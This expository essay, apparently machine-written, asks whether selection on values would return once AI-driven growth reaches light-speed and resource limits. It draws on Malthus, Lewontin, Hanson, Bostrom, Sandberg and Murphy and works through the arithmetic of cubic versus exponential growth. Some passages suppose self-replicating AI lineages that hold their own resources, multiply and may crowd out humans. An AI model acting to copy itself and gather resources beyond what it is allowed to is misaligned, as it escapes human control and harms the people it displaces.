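# Selection on values after AI-driven growth reaches physical limits

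## The question and the ideas it uses

Selection on values is a change in which values are common, caused by agents with some values multiplying or gaining resources faster than agents with others. Several economists and philosophers who write about the far future have asked whether such selection would become strong once AI-driven growth had used up most of the resources within reach. The worry starts from a difference in growth rates. Software can multiply exponentially for as long as there is hardware to run it. The total matter and energy a civilization can collect grows roughly as the cube of time at best, because the civilization cannot expand faster than light.

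A digital agent is a mind or AI system that runs as software, so anyone with spare hardware can copy it. Suppose that a population of one million digital agents can double every year, that each agent needs one unit of resources a year to keep running, and that their territory yields a billion units a year, a thousand times what they need at first. After ten years there are 1,024 million agents, and they need more than the territory yields. A territory a thousand times richer would support this growth for only ten more years. If the original yield instead grew by a billion units every year, the population would still overtake it during the fourteenth year. From then on the agents must copy themselves less or each live on less, and those who are numerous or rich by that time may want different things from the first million.

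### Malthus's two ratios

Malthus (1798), in *An Essay on the Principle of Population*, described the same mismatch for people and food. He argued that unchecked population grows geometrically, multiplying by the same factor each period, while food grows arithmetically, increasing by the same amount each period. He took his population rate from the United States, where land was plentiful and the population had doubled in twenty-five years. For food, he supposed that Britain might add an amount equal to its present produce every twenty-five years, which he thought far more than any farmer could manage. Starting with seven million people and just enough food for them, Britain would have fourteen million people and food for fourteen million after twenty-five years. After fifty years it would have twenty-eight million people and food for twenty-one million, and after a century, 112 million people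 and food for thirty-five million. For the earth as a whole, the ratio of people to food after 225 years would be 512 to 10.

Malthus knew that the unfed seventy-seven million could never exist, because food shortages would stop population growth earlier. In his example, the population rises from seven million to eight while the harvest stays the same. Each person's share of food shrinks, wages fall because there are more labourers, and food prices rise. People put off marrying or struggle to raise the children they have, until the population stops growing. Meanwhile, cheap labour encourages farmers to plough new land. The food supply catches up, families grow again, and the cycle repeats. In what economists call a Malthusian regime, population rises until income per head falls to subsistence, the income at which a population just replaces itself. A better harvest therefore ends in more people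 living about as poorly as before.

The argument does not depend on food growing by equal steps, an assumption Malthus did little to justify. Goff points out in *Limits to Growth* that the argument works for any food supply that grows more slowly than exponentially. If population grows as 2<sup>t</sup> and resources grow as t<sup>k</sup>, for any fixed power k, then the logarithm of population rises in proportion to t, while the logarithm of resources rises only in proportion to log t. Population therefore eventually exceeds resources, however large k is. Even exponential growth in food would fail to keep up if its percentage rate stayed below the rate at which people could multiply.

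Whether Malthus was right about human history is a separate question. A post on the economics site Econlib calls his model a "colossal failure" for biological people over the last few centuries, but says it would apply well to minds that can be copied like software.

### What selection needs

Scarcity can change how people behave without selection. Part of Malthus's essay argues against the philosopher William Godwin, who had imagined a society of equals moved by benevolence. Malthus assumed such a society, with no war, no luxury and food shared according to need, and then supposed that its population grew faster than its food supply. By the second doubling, seven million people had nothing to eat, and benevolence was "repressed by the chilling breath of want". Within fifty years, violence and fraud had returned. In this account, hunger makes the same people, or their children, less kind,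 and their kindness might return if they were fed. Selection can make a society less kind without anyone changing their mind, because kind people leave fewer successors or come to own less. A later good harvest does not restore their numbers or their share of wealth.

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced natural selection to three conditions: individuals vary, the variants differ in how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in this respect. He left the mechanism of inheritance open, so it can be cultural as well as genetic. He also did not require scarcity. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the strain that divides faster still becomes a larger share of the total. Selection on values could therefore begin long before a civilization reached any physical limit. At the limit, slower growers may stop growing altogether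 or shrink, whereas before they only lost share.

Values can meet all three conditions. They vary between agents, so one agent spends its spare income on music and another spends it on more copies of itself. They also pass from parent to child, loosely through upbringing among humans and far more faithfully when someone copies a program. Wealth can stand in for offspring in the condition about reproduction. An agent that never copies itself but reinvests everything it earns will control a growing share of resources, and that share matters as much as the number of agents if the question is how those resources are eventually used.

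A lineage is an agent together with its copies and successors, so far as they inherit its values. Suppose two lineages start with equal wealth. The first reinvests all its gains and doubles every year, while the second spends a tenth of its gains on music and grows by 90 percent a year. The second lineage holds about 7 percent of the total after fifty years and about 0.6 percent after a hundred, though it is immensely richer than when it began.

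Which trait spreads depends on the environment. Lewontin reports experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues on strands of RNA copying themselves in a test tube. When a chemical that slows copying was present, the ordinary strand doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage.

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) uses the same parts in a simulation of AI models. Each model carries a set of beliefs. A child model starts with an exact copy of its parent's beliefs, and mutation may then replace some of them. The chance that a model becomes a parent is proportional to e<sup>βF</sup>, where F is its fitness score and β sets the strength of selection. At β = 0 the score has no effect, and at β = 3 a model one point ahead of another is about twenty times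 as likely to reproduce. The formula works for any F, so which beliefs spread depends heavily on what earns a high score.

According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), user demand is currently the selective pressure on AI systems, which have no history of selection for survival, growth and reproduction. The paper concludes that today's systems have acquired preferences but no inherent values. That seems a fair description of a product, but it would no longer fit if agents held their own resources and could pay for their own copies. F would then measure how well their values served their own growth. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), suggests this might start when the first advanced AI system able to replicate itself and bind its descendants to a stable design founds a lineage, which would grow exponentially if births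 outnumbered deaths. Agents with no interest in copying themselves would also be affected, because they would compete for resources with the expanding lineages.

### How digital agents differ from people

Among humans such selection is slow. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) mentions the Hutterites, a religious group in the United States that averaged nine children per family for a century. A minority like that could in principle come to dominate a population, but only over many generations. Modern growth has lasted a few centuries, or about a dozen generations, and the world has changed too fast in that time for selection to keep up.

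Hanson wrote about uploads, digital agents made by modelling a particular human brain in enough detail for the model to behave as the person did. A copy of an upload can start work at once, without a childhood or training, so the population can grow as fast as factories make hardware and somebody pays for it. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) argues that, for digital minds in general, population changes that would take humans several centuries could happen in a fraction of one human lifetime. Unlike a child, who may reject everything its parents believe, a new copy starts with all of the original's values and beliefs. It can diverge from the original only through later experience or because someone edits it.

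Hanson's example of a contract lawyer shows the combined effect of fast copying and exact inheritance. Suppose an uploaded lawyer would agree to be copied whenever the copy could earn enough to repay the loan for its hardware and have a life she thinks worth living. She keeps making copies while wages stay above that level. Other uploaded lawyers may refuse to copy themselves, but this does not keep wages from falling. Unless someone stops the copying, pay for contract law falls to about the lowest wage that any one such lawyer will accept, and a large fraction of all contract lawyers are then copies of her. Contract lawyers are then poorer, and many share her values, especially her willingness to live on little.

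The subsistence wage for a digital agent is roughly the cost of the hardware and energy it runs on. Shulman and Bostrom expect that cost to fall well below the cost of keeping a human brain and body alive. In their hypothetical example, the energy needed to sustain one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. If wages fell to the digital subsistence level, they might then be too low for a human to survive on.

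A drawback of exact copying is that copies share their mistakes. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models a lineage whose copies all face the same choice in each generation. In 80 percent of generations the environment rewards copies that carry out a task, and in the other 20 percent it rewards those that observe a rule of conduct. Copies that chose the other action leave no successors. A single copy does best by always choosing the task, which succeeds 80 percent of the time, but a lineage of such copies dies out in the first generation that rewards conduct. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run divides its copies 80 to 20, even though each copy then succeeds only 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The exact split depends on the model's all-or-nothing rule, but the result is still a reason not to assume that the most single-minded lineage must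 win.

Large teams of AI copies already exist. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, all ran on the same Anthropic AI model. In 28.7 hours they produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, starting from 47 already proved lemmas. Hardware limited the number of agents. When 100 agents shared a single machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk or processing power ran out, so the researchers moved each agent to its own virtual machine. The agents owned nothing and did not decide how many of them there should be, so the experiment illustrates how easily AI agents can be copied but provides little evidence about selection.

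### Surplus and surplus values

Surplus is what an agent has left after providing for its subsistence, upkeep and defence. In *An Essay on the Principle of Population*, Malthus denied that a whole society could ever live in "ease, happiness, and comparative leisure", which amounts to denying that a surplus for everyone could last. Hanson describes the present as an exception. In *dreamtime drift*, a post looking back on his essay "This is the Dreamtime", he quotes his earlier claim that rich people today have enough wealth to cushion their mistakes, so they can live long and happily while holding values that don't help them survive or multiply.

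Surplus values are values whose pursuit uses up surplus without helping an agent survive, copy itself or gain resources. The usual examples are leisure, art and care for those too weak to give anything back. Conscious enjoyment may be another, if a mind can do all its work without it. Schwitzgebel mentions the philosopher Susan Schneider's suggestion that a superintelligent AI might not be conscious, because automatic processing would be enough for everything it had to do.

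However, nobody can draw up the list in advance, because some of these things may help an agent compete. Hanson expects selection among uploads to remove "frills", meaning consumption that does not contribute its share to long-term productivity. But he thinks a lineage might benefit from some leisure, and he expects uploads that copy themselves wildly, for the love of having copies, to lose out eventually to more careful ones. Schwitzgebel goes further and suggests that evolution might favor cooperation, loyalty, artistic taste, and even great benevolence. If care for the weak made an agent a more trusted partner, only the care beyond what earned that trust would be a surplus value and exposed to selection.

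### Three views

One view is that scarcity returns and selection favors agents that spend almost nothing on surplus values, until they hold nearly all resources. A second is that agents with good values can copy any rival's way of gaining resources and postpone their own spending, so ruthlessness brings no lasting advantage. The third is that an agreement among the competitors, or a single authority strong enough to restrain them, could limit the competition before it consumes the surplus.

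## How physical limits turn exponential growth into cubic growth

All three views start from the light-speed limit on expansion. Calculating when this limit starts to matter takes little more than school mathematics, although the real universe differs in several ways from what the simplest calculation assumes.

### The growing sphere

Suppose that settlers leave one point in all directions at a constant speed v and claim everything they pass. After t years they hold a sphere of radius vt. If every cubic light-year contains the same amount ρ of usable resources, their total is

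R(t) = (4/3)πρv<sup>3</sup>t<sup>3</sup>

*What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* (Sandberg and Manheim, 2021) gives the same expression, with v set to the speed of light, as the most anyone could acquire from nature.

Settlers add territory at the surface of an expanding sphere, so they add more each year than the year before, but each addition is a smaller percentage of what they already hold. R increases by 4πρv<sup>3</sup>t<sup>2</sup> a year, and dividing this by R gives a growth rate of 3/t. That is 3 percent a year after a century, 0.3 percent after a thousand years and 0.0003 percent after a million. The growth rate doesn't depend on speed or density. Settlers who move at 1 percent of the speed of light hold a millionth as much as settlers who move at the speed of light, but at any given date their holdings grow by the same percentage.

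A population growing at a constant rate g follows N(t) = N<sub>0</sub>e<sup>gt</sup>. If its resources R grow in proportion to t<sup>3</sup>, resources per head, R/N, are proportional to t<sup>3</sup>e<sup>−gt</sup> and grow at the rate 3/t − g. They rise until t = 3/g, then fall because the population is growing faster than its resources. This turning point comes after 300 years if the population grows at 1 percent a year, and after 4.3 years if it doubles every year (g = ln 2 ≈ 0.69).

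Shares are largest at the turning point, so nobody has to be poor yet. The larger the peak share, the longer it takes to fall to subsistence. If the peak share is a thousand times subsistence, a population growing at 1 percent a year reaches subsistence around year 1,470, and one that doubles every year does so around year 21.

The same limit follows from the speed the frontier would need to keep up with exponential growth. For resources to grow at rate g, the radius X of the sphere must grow at rate g/3, because volume is proportional to the cube of the radius. The frontier then moves at speed gX/3, which reaches the speed of light c when X = 3c/g. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) derives this limit for a civilization's energy use. The frontier would have to move at light speed once it is 300 light-years from home at 1 percent annual growth, or 20 light-years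 from home at 15 percent.

The idea predates the current interest in AI. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) reports that von Hoerner discussed the problem of sustained growth in 1975 and that McInnes called the idea the "light cage limit" in 2002. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2018) repeats the calculation with recent human population growth rates of 0.87 to 1.23 percent a year. At those rates, the frontier would have to reach light speed between the years 2900 and 3400, at 70 to 100 parsecs (about 230 to 330 light-years) from Earth.

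McInnes expected this to be followed by either a social collapse that ends in extinction or a coordinated, voluntary check on growth. A third possibility is a Malthusian regime, which needs no coordination.

### Running through the nearer resources

Exponential growth would also use up all nearby resources surprisingly fast. In a September 2009 post on the limits to growth, Hanson supposed that the world economy kept doubling every fifteen years for another 10,000 years. That is about 667 doublings, or a factor of roughly 10<sup>200</sup>. The solar system contains some 10<sup>57</sup> atoms and the galaxy some 10<sup>70</sup>. If we start from about ten billion people, each atom in the galaxy would have to support the equivalent of 10<sup>140</sup> people at today's standard of living. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017) points out that after 3,000 years of such growth,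 every atom in the galaxy would already have to support one person at that standard, and nobody could reach more than a small part of the galaxy in that time.

In *Limits to economic growth*, the physicist Tom Murphy (2022) does a similar calculation for energy. He assumes growth of 2.3 percent a year, which is close to the historical average and conveniently multiplies energy use by ten each century. Humanity now uses about 18 trillion watts. At that growth rate, it would use more than all the sunlight that falls on Earth in just over 400 years, and the entire output of the Sun in 1,300. After another 1,100 years, it would need the output of all hundred billion stars in the Milky Way, but light takes 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so most of those stars would be too far away to reach in time. Murphy uses these figures to show that the extrapolation is absurd, and expects energy growth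 to stop much sooner.

Waste heat would limit energy use on Earth even if fuel were unlimited. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can shed more heat only by getting hotter. If energy use grew 2.3 percent a year, the surface would reach the boiling point of water in a little over 400 years. Fusion therefore could not sustain this growth on Earth, or for long in space, where within about 1,400 years any energy source would have to produce more power than the Sun.

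Nachtrieb and Smith calculate the time until energy use reaches each limit with a single formula, t = k/r, where r is the growth rate of energy use. The coefficient k is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the limit to today's use, with an adjustment where the limit is a stock of fuel. The Sun's output is about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> times present energy use, but k is only 30.6. Dividing their values of k by three growth rates gives the following waiting times.

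| Limit reached | 1% a year | 3% a year | 15% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sunlight falling on Earth | 910 years | 300 years | 61 years |
| Waste heat boils the oceans | 1,000 years | 330 years | 67 years |
| All deuterium (fusion fuel) in seawater | 1,930 years | 680 years | 147 years |
| Entire output of the Sun | 3,060 years | 1,020 years | 204 years |
| Frontier must move at light speed | 4,360 years | 1,340 years | 237 years |

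Nachtrieb and Smith set r at 15 percent because the power demand of AI has grown at about that rate over the past five years. They mention feedback loops that could sustain this growth, such as falling costs that lead to more use, and reasons it might slow by itself, such as energy prices and a shortage of training data. Even if the growth continues at 15 percent, their timetable is somewhat too short, because it applies the AI growth rate to all of the world's energy use from the start, whereas AI accounted for only 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024. Growing from 1.5 percent to 100 percent of a total takes 28 years at that rate, so each date in the last column should be at least 28 years later.

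Extrapolating from earlier jumps in the growth rate, Hanson suggested that within about seventy years the economy might enter a new, much faster growth mode and double every seven to sixteen days. With a doubling time of fifteen days, the 667 doublings would take 27 years instead of 10,000. No economy could complete them, because to sustain this growth its frontier would have to move at light speed when it was about two light-months from the Sun, far short of the nearest star.

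A civilization that grows faster reaches the physical limits sooner, and it is smaller when it reaches the light-speed limit. On Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, a civilization growing at 1 percent a year controls about 440,000 times the Sun's output when its frontier can no longer expand fast enough to sustain that growth, compared with about 130 times for one growing at 15 percent.

### The uneven universe

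The smooth sphere poorly describes the first few years of expansion, because nearly all the matter within four light-years of Earth belongs to the Sun and its planets. A civilization that has used up the solar system gets nothing more until its probes reach another star, which takes more than four years at the speed of light and more than forty at a tenth of it. If its population kept doubling every year through a forty-two-year gap, it would multiply about four trillion times with no new resources. That is nearly as many doublings as it would take to go from today's energy use to the full output of the Sun.

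The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) that the gaps between planets, solar systems and galaxies create natural stopping points, because making fuller use of one seems much easier than moving up to the next. He estimates that a planet like Earth offers about 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts, a star like the Sun 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> and a galaxy like the Milky Way 4 × 10<sup>37</sup>. A civilization could easily spend a long time close to the limit of one scale, with its resources almost constant, before it gained much from the next.

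Inside the galaxy, growth is roughly cubic at first, because the settled sphere is small and has stars on every side. But the Milky Way's disc is only one or two thousand light-years thick. Once the sphere extends beyond the disc above and below, settlers gain new stars only around the outer edge. Their territory is then roughly a flat cylinder of volume πh(vt)<sup>2</sup>, where h is the thickness of the disc, and its growth rate falls to 2/t. This change comes too late to affect the turning point for a population growing at 1 percent a year, which occurs when the sphere's radius is 300 light-years or less. After the change, however, territory per person falls faster than the cubic formula predicts.

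There is another gap beyond the disc. Sandberg and Manheim estimate that settlers would need at least 60,000 years to reach the far end of the Milky Way. Almost all of its small satellite galaxies are within a million light-years, and the next million light-years or so contain little before Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy. Sandberg and Manheim conclude that humanity's room for expansion is rather limited for the next two million years.

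*The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, estimates the number of settled stars with a formula that uses two star densities. One applies out to 130,000 light-years, which covers the whole Milky Way, and the other, the much lower density of the surrounding supercluster, applies to everything further away. If settlement expands at constant speed, the number of settled stars follows one cubic path inside the galaxy and a slower one outside it. The formula is crude, as Tarsney acknowledges, because it spreads the stars of a flat disc evenly through a ball and so undercounts those near the Sun. But it captures the main point, which is that early settlement moves through a region unusually dense with stars, while the long expansion afterwards moves through much emptier space.

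The cube law becomes a good approximation only at intergalactic scales. Ord uses an estimate of 0.0009 galaxies per cube a million light-years on a side, which puts neighbouring galaxies about ten million light-years apart. Cosmologists often treat matter as evenly spread only on scales above 300 million light-years. Sandberg (2018) notes in *Space races* that most resources are therefore remote. Half the volume of any sphere lies in the outer fifth of its radius. But by the time a frontier moving near light speed has gone 300 million light-years, the cubic growth rate, 3/t, has fallen to a millionth of a percent a year. Any population that can double even once in ten million years can grow faster than that.

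### The edge of the reachable universe

Cubic growth also ends, because the expansion of space is accelerating. Distant galaxies recede so fast that light leaving Earth today will never reach them. Ord uses the term "affectable universe" for the region this light can reach, and puts its present radius at 16.5 billion light-years. It contains about 20 billion galaxies and between 10<sup>21</sup> and 10<sup>23</sup> stars in total. Sandberg and Manheim give a radius of 14.5 billion light-years, and Sandberg's earlier report gives about 15.4 billion. The highest estimate implies nearly 50% more volume than the lowest, which matters little next to the other uncertainties.

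Fewer than 5 percent of observable galaxies lie inside this boundary. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), light from galaxies at the boundary reaches Earth with a redshift of about 1.8, meaning its wavelength has stretched to 2.8 times the original. Most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field, a long-exposure photograph of distant space, are already beyond the boundary.

Real probes would reach less than light does. At a steady tenth of light speed, they could cover a tenth of the distance and reach a thousandth of the matter. Keeping a steady speed is difficult because the expansion of space slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies around it. Sandberg calculates that a probe launched once at half the speed of light could eventually travel about 4 billion light-years in present-day distance. If it stopped every billion years to accelerate again, it could go 86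 percent further, and more than six times the volume would be within reach. Such launches use energy from the same resources that the settlers are trying to gather.

The boundary closes in slowly, so each year of delay puts about three more galaxies out of reach, or one part in five billion of the total. A delay of a billion years would lose about a fifth. A frontier expanding at light speed from now would reach half of the galaxies it could ever reach within 30 billion years, 90 percent within 60 billion and 99 percent within 100 billion. After about 150 billion years, travellers could no longer leave the Local Group, the small cluster of 55 galaxies, including the Milky Way, that gravity holds together. Its inhabitants would then have a fixed stock of matter and energy.

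These distances depend on the standard cosmological model, in which dark energy makes the expansion of the universe accelerate, and Ord warns that some evidence casts doubt on it. Sandberg and Manheim say that without dark energy, settlers might keep gathering matter with no final limit until the matter itself decayed. Their growth still wouldn't be exponential, because they could travel no faster than light.

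### Getting more out of each atom

Technology could get far more out of the same atoms than it does now, but a gain of this kind multiplies the limit by a fixed factor, which allows only a fixed number of extra doublings under exponential growth. For example, stars turn less than 0.1 percent of their mass into starlight, whereas matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7 percent of its mass as light. A 57-fold gain in energy allows about six more doublings.

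The computer scientist Nick Szabo proposed a much larger gain on his blog Unenumerated. He argued that atoms are a wasteful way to store information. If engineers could convert all the protons and neutrons in the Sun into photons, and store 10<sup>30</sup> bits in each photon, they could store 10<sup>97</sup> bits, or 10<sup>40</sup> for every atom in the solar system. Nobody knows how to break up a proton using a reasonable amount of energy, or whether it can be done at all, and Szabo calls the idea very speculative. If it works, and if each atom could otherwise have stored one bit, the gain equals 133 doublings. That is 2,000 years of growth at a doubling every fifteen years, or 133 years at a doubling every year. Szabo concludes that using photons would only postpone Malthusian limits.

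Physics limits computation as well as storage. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites a calculation by the physicist Seth Lloyd that, if computing power doubled every two years, computers would reach the theoretical limit for a kilogram of matter in about 250 years. The physicists Krauss and Starkman allowed for expansion into space at light speed and still found that such doubling could not last more than 600 years.

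A civilization could get more computation from a given stock of energy by waiting, because erasing a bit of information takes less energy at lower temperatures and the universe is cooling. Ord calculates that a civilization that waited 500 billion years could perform a trillion times as much computation with the same energy, if it could build hardware that worked in such cold. Other researchers have questioned the strategy. Even if it worked, it would not help a population that doubles every year and needs its computation now.

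### Whether value has a limit

Murphy argues that economic output, meaning whatever people value, cannot keep growing indefinitely once physical inputs such as energy and computation stop growing. If half the economy depends on physical resources when they stop growing, and the total economy keeps growing tenfold per century, the physical part falls to 5 percent of the economy after one century and 0.5 percent after two. Food and energy would then cost almost nothing relative to incomes. Murphy finds this ludicrous because one rich person could buy the entire supply and raise the price.

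The economic argument here is weaker than the physical one. According to the blog Expected Optimism, Hanson replied that an economy can keep growing with one input held constant as long as some other input grows, and another critic added that a fixed quantity of energy could take a rising share of spending. In a textbook model, output is E<sup>0.1</sup>K<sup>0.9</sup>, where E is energy and K is everything else. If E stays fixed and K grows by 2 percent a year, output grows by about 1.8 percent. The price of energy rises with output, so energy's share of total income stays at a tenth and energy never becomes nearly free. Hanson still expects exponential growth to end, but because of diminishing returns to everything, including new ideas.

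The economist Bryan Caplan doubted even that, asking on Econlib (2009) why growth of 1 percent, or 10 percent, could not continue forever inside simulations, since "Economics is about value, not matter". When Hanson answered with his count of atoms, Caplan offered a thought experiment in Econlib's *robins atoms* (2009) about a universe that contains one person and a virtual reality machine that makes whatever he thinks of happen. Caplan asked why, if this person regards the simulation as a good substitute for actual reality, we should not say that his standard of living is infinitely higher than ours.

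Hanson replied that he doubted virtual life, however enjoyable, could be so good that people would pass up a highly probable improvement in their real lives. One of Caplan's readers argued that if the man satisfies his strongest desires first, each further satisfaction is worth less than the one before, and infinitely many of them may still add up to a finite total.

Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, later gave a numerical version of this kind of test. He had argued that 8,200 more years of 2 percent growth would require several economies the size of today's for every atom in the galaxy, and some readers saw no reason why human creativity could not supply them. In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky agrees that this is conceivable. If someone discovered an experience that the market valued at 10<sup>85</sup> dollars, a single person having it would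 make the economy large enough. But that price is about 10<sup>71</sup> times the world's annual output, and a risk-neutral person who valued the experience that highly would accept almost certain death for one chance in 10<sup>71</sup> of having it. If every atom in the galaxy were a person who took this gamble, they would probably all die.

Karnofsky then makes the most generous assumptions he can. He imagines that the best second of someone's life is worth a year of the whole world's output, that every second of a year is that good, and that every atom in the galaxy is a person living through such a year. Growth of 2 percent a year would reach even this total in about 9,000 years. (He says 9,150 because he put ten times too many seconds into a year, which shifts the date by little more than a century.) Sandberg and Manheim similarly imagine the entire mass of the Milky Way turned into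 human beings, each producing 10<sup>100</sup> dollars of value a year, and find that over 100,000 years this amounts to an annual growth rate of 0.3 percent.

None of this proves that value per atom has a ceiling, and Karnofsky says he did not mean it as a mathematical proof. The best argument against a ceiling concerns combinations. A store of n bits can be in 2<sup>n</sup> different states, so each added bit doubles the number of possible designs. If storage grew with the cube of time, the number of possible designs would grow faster than exponentially. Sandberg and Manheim accept that the highest value a physical system could represent might therefore grow exponentially, at least until the system reached the limits of storage and energy. Their claim that economic growth must become polynomial holds only if the value that a given amount of matter can produce has a maximum.

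The best design need not keep improving by a fixed percentage each year, even if the supply of designs is unlimited. Hanson expects people eventually to learn everything worth knowing about how to arrange atoms. Karnofsky adds that a civilization that understood what it valued, and how to arrange matter to get it, would probably come close to the best arrangement quickly and then stop improving, rather than gain 2 percent a year for thousands of years. That seems more likely, but it is a judgment about what minds can value and does not follow from physics.

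Much of this dispute doesn't matter for a population that can copy itself, because a finite supply of hardware and energy supports a finite number of digital agents, whatever each one's experiences are worth. Readers of Caplan's first post noticed this at once. The economist Tyler Cowen suggested that Caplan was helping Hanson's case, since virtual people would be the easiest of all to produce, and another reader pointed out that computing power spent on additional minds can't be used to make virtual worlds more compelling. Caplan's argument does affect how bad subsistence would be. If a pleasant virtual life costs almost nothing to run, agents who earn barely enough to keep their hardware going might still enjoy one. However, the man with the perfect machine in Caplan's example has the universe to himself, and he would have to share his computing power as soon as he made a copy.

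## The view that scarcity returns and selection takes over

The best-known argument for this view is Hanson's essay "This is the Dream Time" (2009). Hanson predicts that most of humanity's distant descendants will live near subsistence and will hold few beliefs or values that keep them from multiplying. Bostrom and Schwitzgebel describe similar futures but start from different points. All three expect competition to return unless something prevents it, but they disagree about how much would be lost.

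### Why the dreamtime would end

Hanson calls the industrial era the "dreamtime," a term from Aboriginal Australian belief for the time whose events establish a society's values and laws. He thinks people today can act on "wildly false beliefs and non-adaptive values" more than anyone before them, because they are rich enough to survive the consequences. A value is non-adaptive, in his sense, if it doesn't help its holders leave descendants. His main example is that people had fewer children as societies grew richer, although they could have afforded more.

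Hanson argues that this era must end because the economy cannot grow faster than the population forever, and income per head has risen only because it has done so until now. Even if income doubled only once a century, a million years of growth would multiply it by about 10<sup>3000</sup>, far more than the atoms of the galaxy could support. He sees no similar obstacle to population growth. People in rich countries have few children on average, but Hutterites, Hmong and Mormons grow much faster, and he expects such groups to outgrow the economy eventually unless strong central controls stop them.

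Caplan's *Good News About Subsistence* quotes a tighter version of Hanson's argument. As long as enough people are free to choose how many children they have, a substantial fraction of the population will eventually have a heritable inclination to double at least once a century. If the economy doubles more slowly than that, income per person must fall. It stops falling at subsistence, because people cannot have children they can't afford. Caplan disputed Hanson's limits on the value of simulated lives, but he agrees with him about biological ones.

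Because the inclination to have many children is heritable, a low average birth rate today gives little reassurance. If one person in ten thousand belonged to a group that doubled every twenty years, and everyone else's numbers stayed constant, the group would equal the rest of the population in about 270 years. Hanson writes in *Don't Enslave Digital Minds* that the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews) have long doubled at this rate, and he expects them to eclipse today's dominant culture within a few centuries if nothing big changes. For humans, the calculation's weakest assumption is that nearly all the children stay in the group and keep its habits. This assumption is much safer for copies of software.

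Hanson also has a theory of why wealth encourages non-adaptive behavior. Few physical goods lasted long among our distant ancestors, so the best things to acquire in good times were allies and a reputation, which would still help in bad times. People therefore evolved to spend more on leisure, charity and morals when they had plenty, and the whole modern era counts as a time of plenty. In a 2021 post, also in *Our Motives*, he adds that people may have evolved to judge their social rank by their absolute wealth. This worked before industry because average wealth differed little between societies. Now almost everyone in a rich country feels like an aristocrat and behaves like one, avoiding violence, caring about a wider circle of people, taking up art and politics, and putting off having children.

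Hanson designed the status theory to fit these trends, so the fit is weak evidence for it, and he describes no test that would distinguish it from other explanations. If he is right, though, some modern values would fade as soon as people became poor, before selection had time to act, much as hunger erodes benevolence in Malthus's reply to Godwin. Selection would then make the change harder to reverse.

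### Copies that earn their running costs

Digital agents would end the dreamtime much sooner. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson points out that people could make digital minds much faster than the economy could grow, so wages would quickly fall to subsistence if regulation allowed it. In this version of the argument, scarcity can return without growth slowing first. In his book-length scenario of an economy run by uploads, output doubles about every month, but the number of uploads grows about as fast. Most uploads therefore barely earn enough to exist, even though they work hard for half or more of their waking hours.

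As in Hanson's example of the contract lawyer, copying stays profitable until the wage has fallen to the running cost. Surplus values then directly put a worker at a disadvantage. Suppose the cheapest worker costs 1.00 units a year to run and competition has pushed the wage down to 1.00. An equally skilled worker that also spends 0.05 on music needs 1.05 and loses money every year. Unless the music makes it better at its job, the worker must live on savings or give the music up.

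Hanson expects most uploads to be copies of about a thousand people, chosen for how well they suit the work. They would be "workaholics" who love their jobs and are as able as Olympic medalists or heads of state. All this might take only a year or two of calendar time, but a typical upload would think about a thousand times as fast as a human and so experience that period as a thousand years or more.

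In this scenario, a mind's running cost is proportional to its speed, so an upload that can no longer find work can retire by slowing down. At a thousandth of its former speed, it costs a thousandth as much per year. The amount an upload needs to subsist therefore depends on its speed, and a modest fund could keep a slow mind running for a very long time.

Funds of this kind also limit how much selection low wages can cause. An agent that owns hardware or land receives rent as well as wages, and can spend the rent on whatever it likes. Its share of wealth shrinks only if other owners reinvest more than it does, or if somebody takes its property. In Hanson's scenario, for example, few biological humans can earn a living, but most retire comfortably on their investments in the upload economy.

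Readers of *Don't Enslave Digital Minds* doubted that this could last. One asked why a culture so well adapted to competition would let weaklings keep useful resources. Hanson answered that industrial societies aren't exterminating traditional farmers, and that farmers didn't exterminate all foragers. The reader replied that foragers survived mainly in places that farmers couldn't reach or didn't want. The reader is more convincing on this point, because humans would own things that digital agents want. Hanson makes a stronger argument in his book-length scenario, where he says the powerful may protect the property of the weak because they rely on the same legal institutions to keep peace among themselves.

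### Bostrom's two scenarios

Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) challenges the belief that evolution tends toward richer and more worthwhile forms of life. It describes two ways evolution under this kind of competition could eliminate such life while technology kept improving.

Bostrom calls one scenario "mindless outsourcers." An upload buys time on an arithmetic module when it needs calculations and hires a language module to put its thoughts into words. A specialized module with many customers may do its task better than any general mind. If this continues, the most productive arrangement might be a network of modules trading services, with no complete mind among them. He fears that such a network might have no conscious experience. Civilization would then contain structures more intelligent than any human, but nobody whose welfare mattered.

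In the other scenario, minds remain conscious but stop doing most of what makes life enjoyable. Humans spend a lot of time on jokes, love, games, dancing, art and friendship. Bostrom calls agents that value such things eudaemonic, from the Greek word for flourishing. If these activities use more resources than they bring in, agents that care only about multiplying will outcompete the eudaemonic ones.

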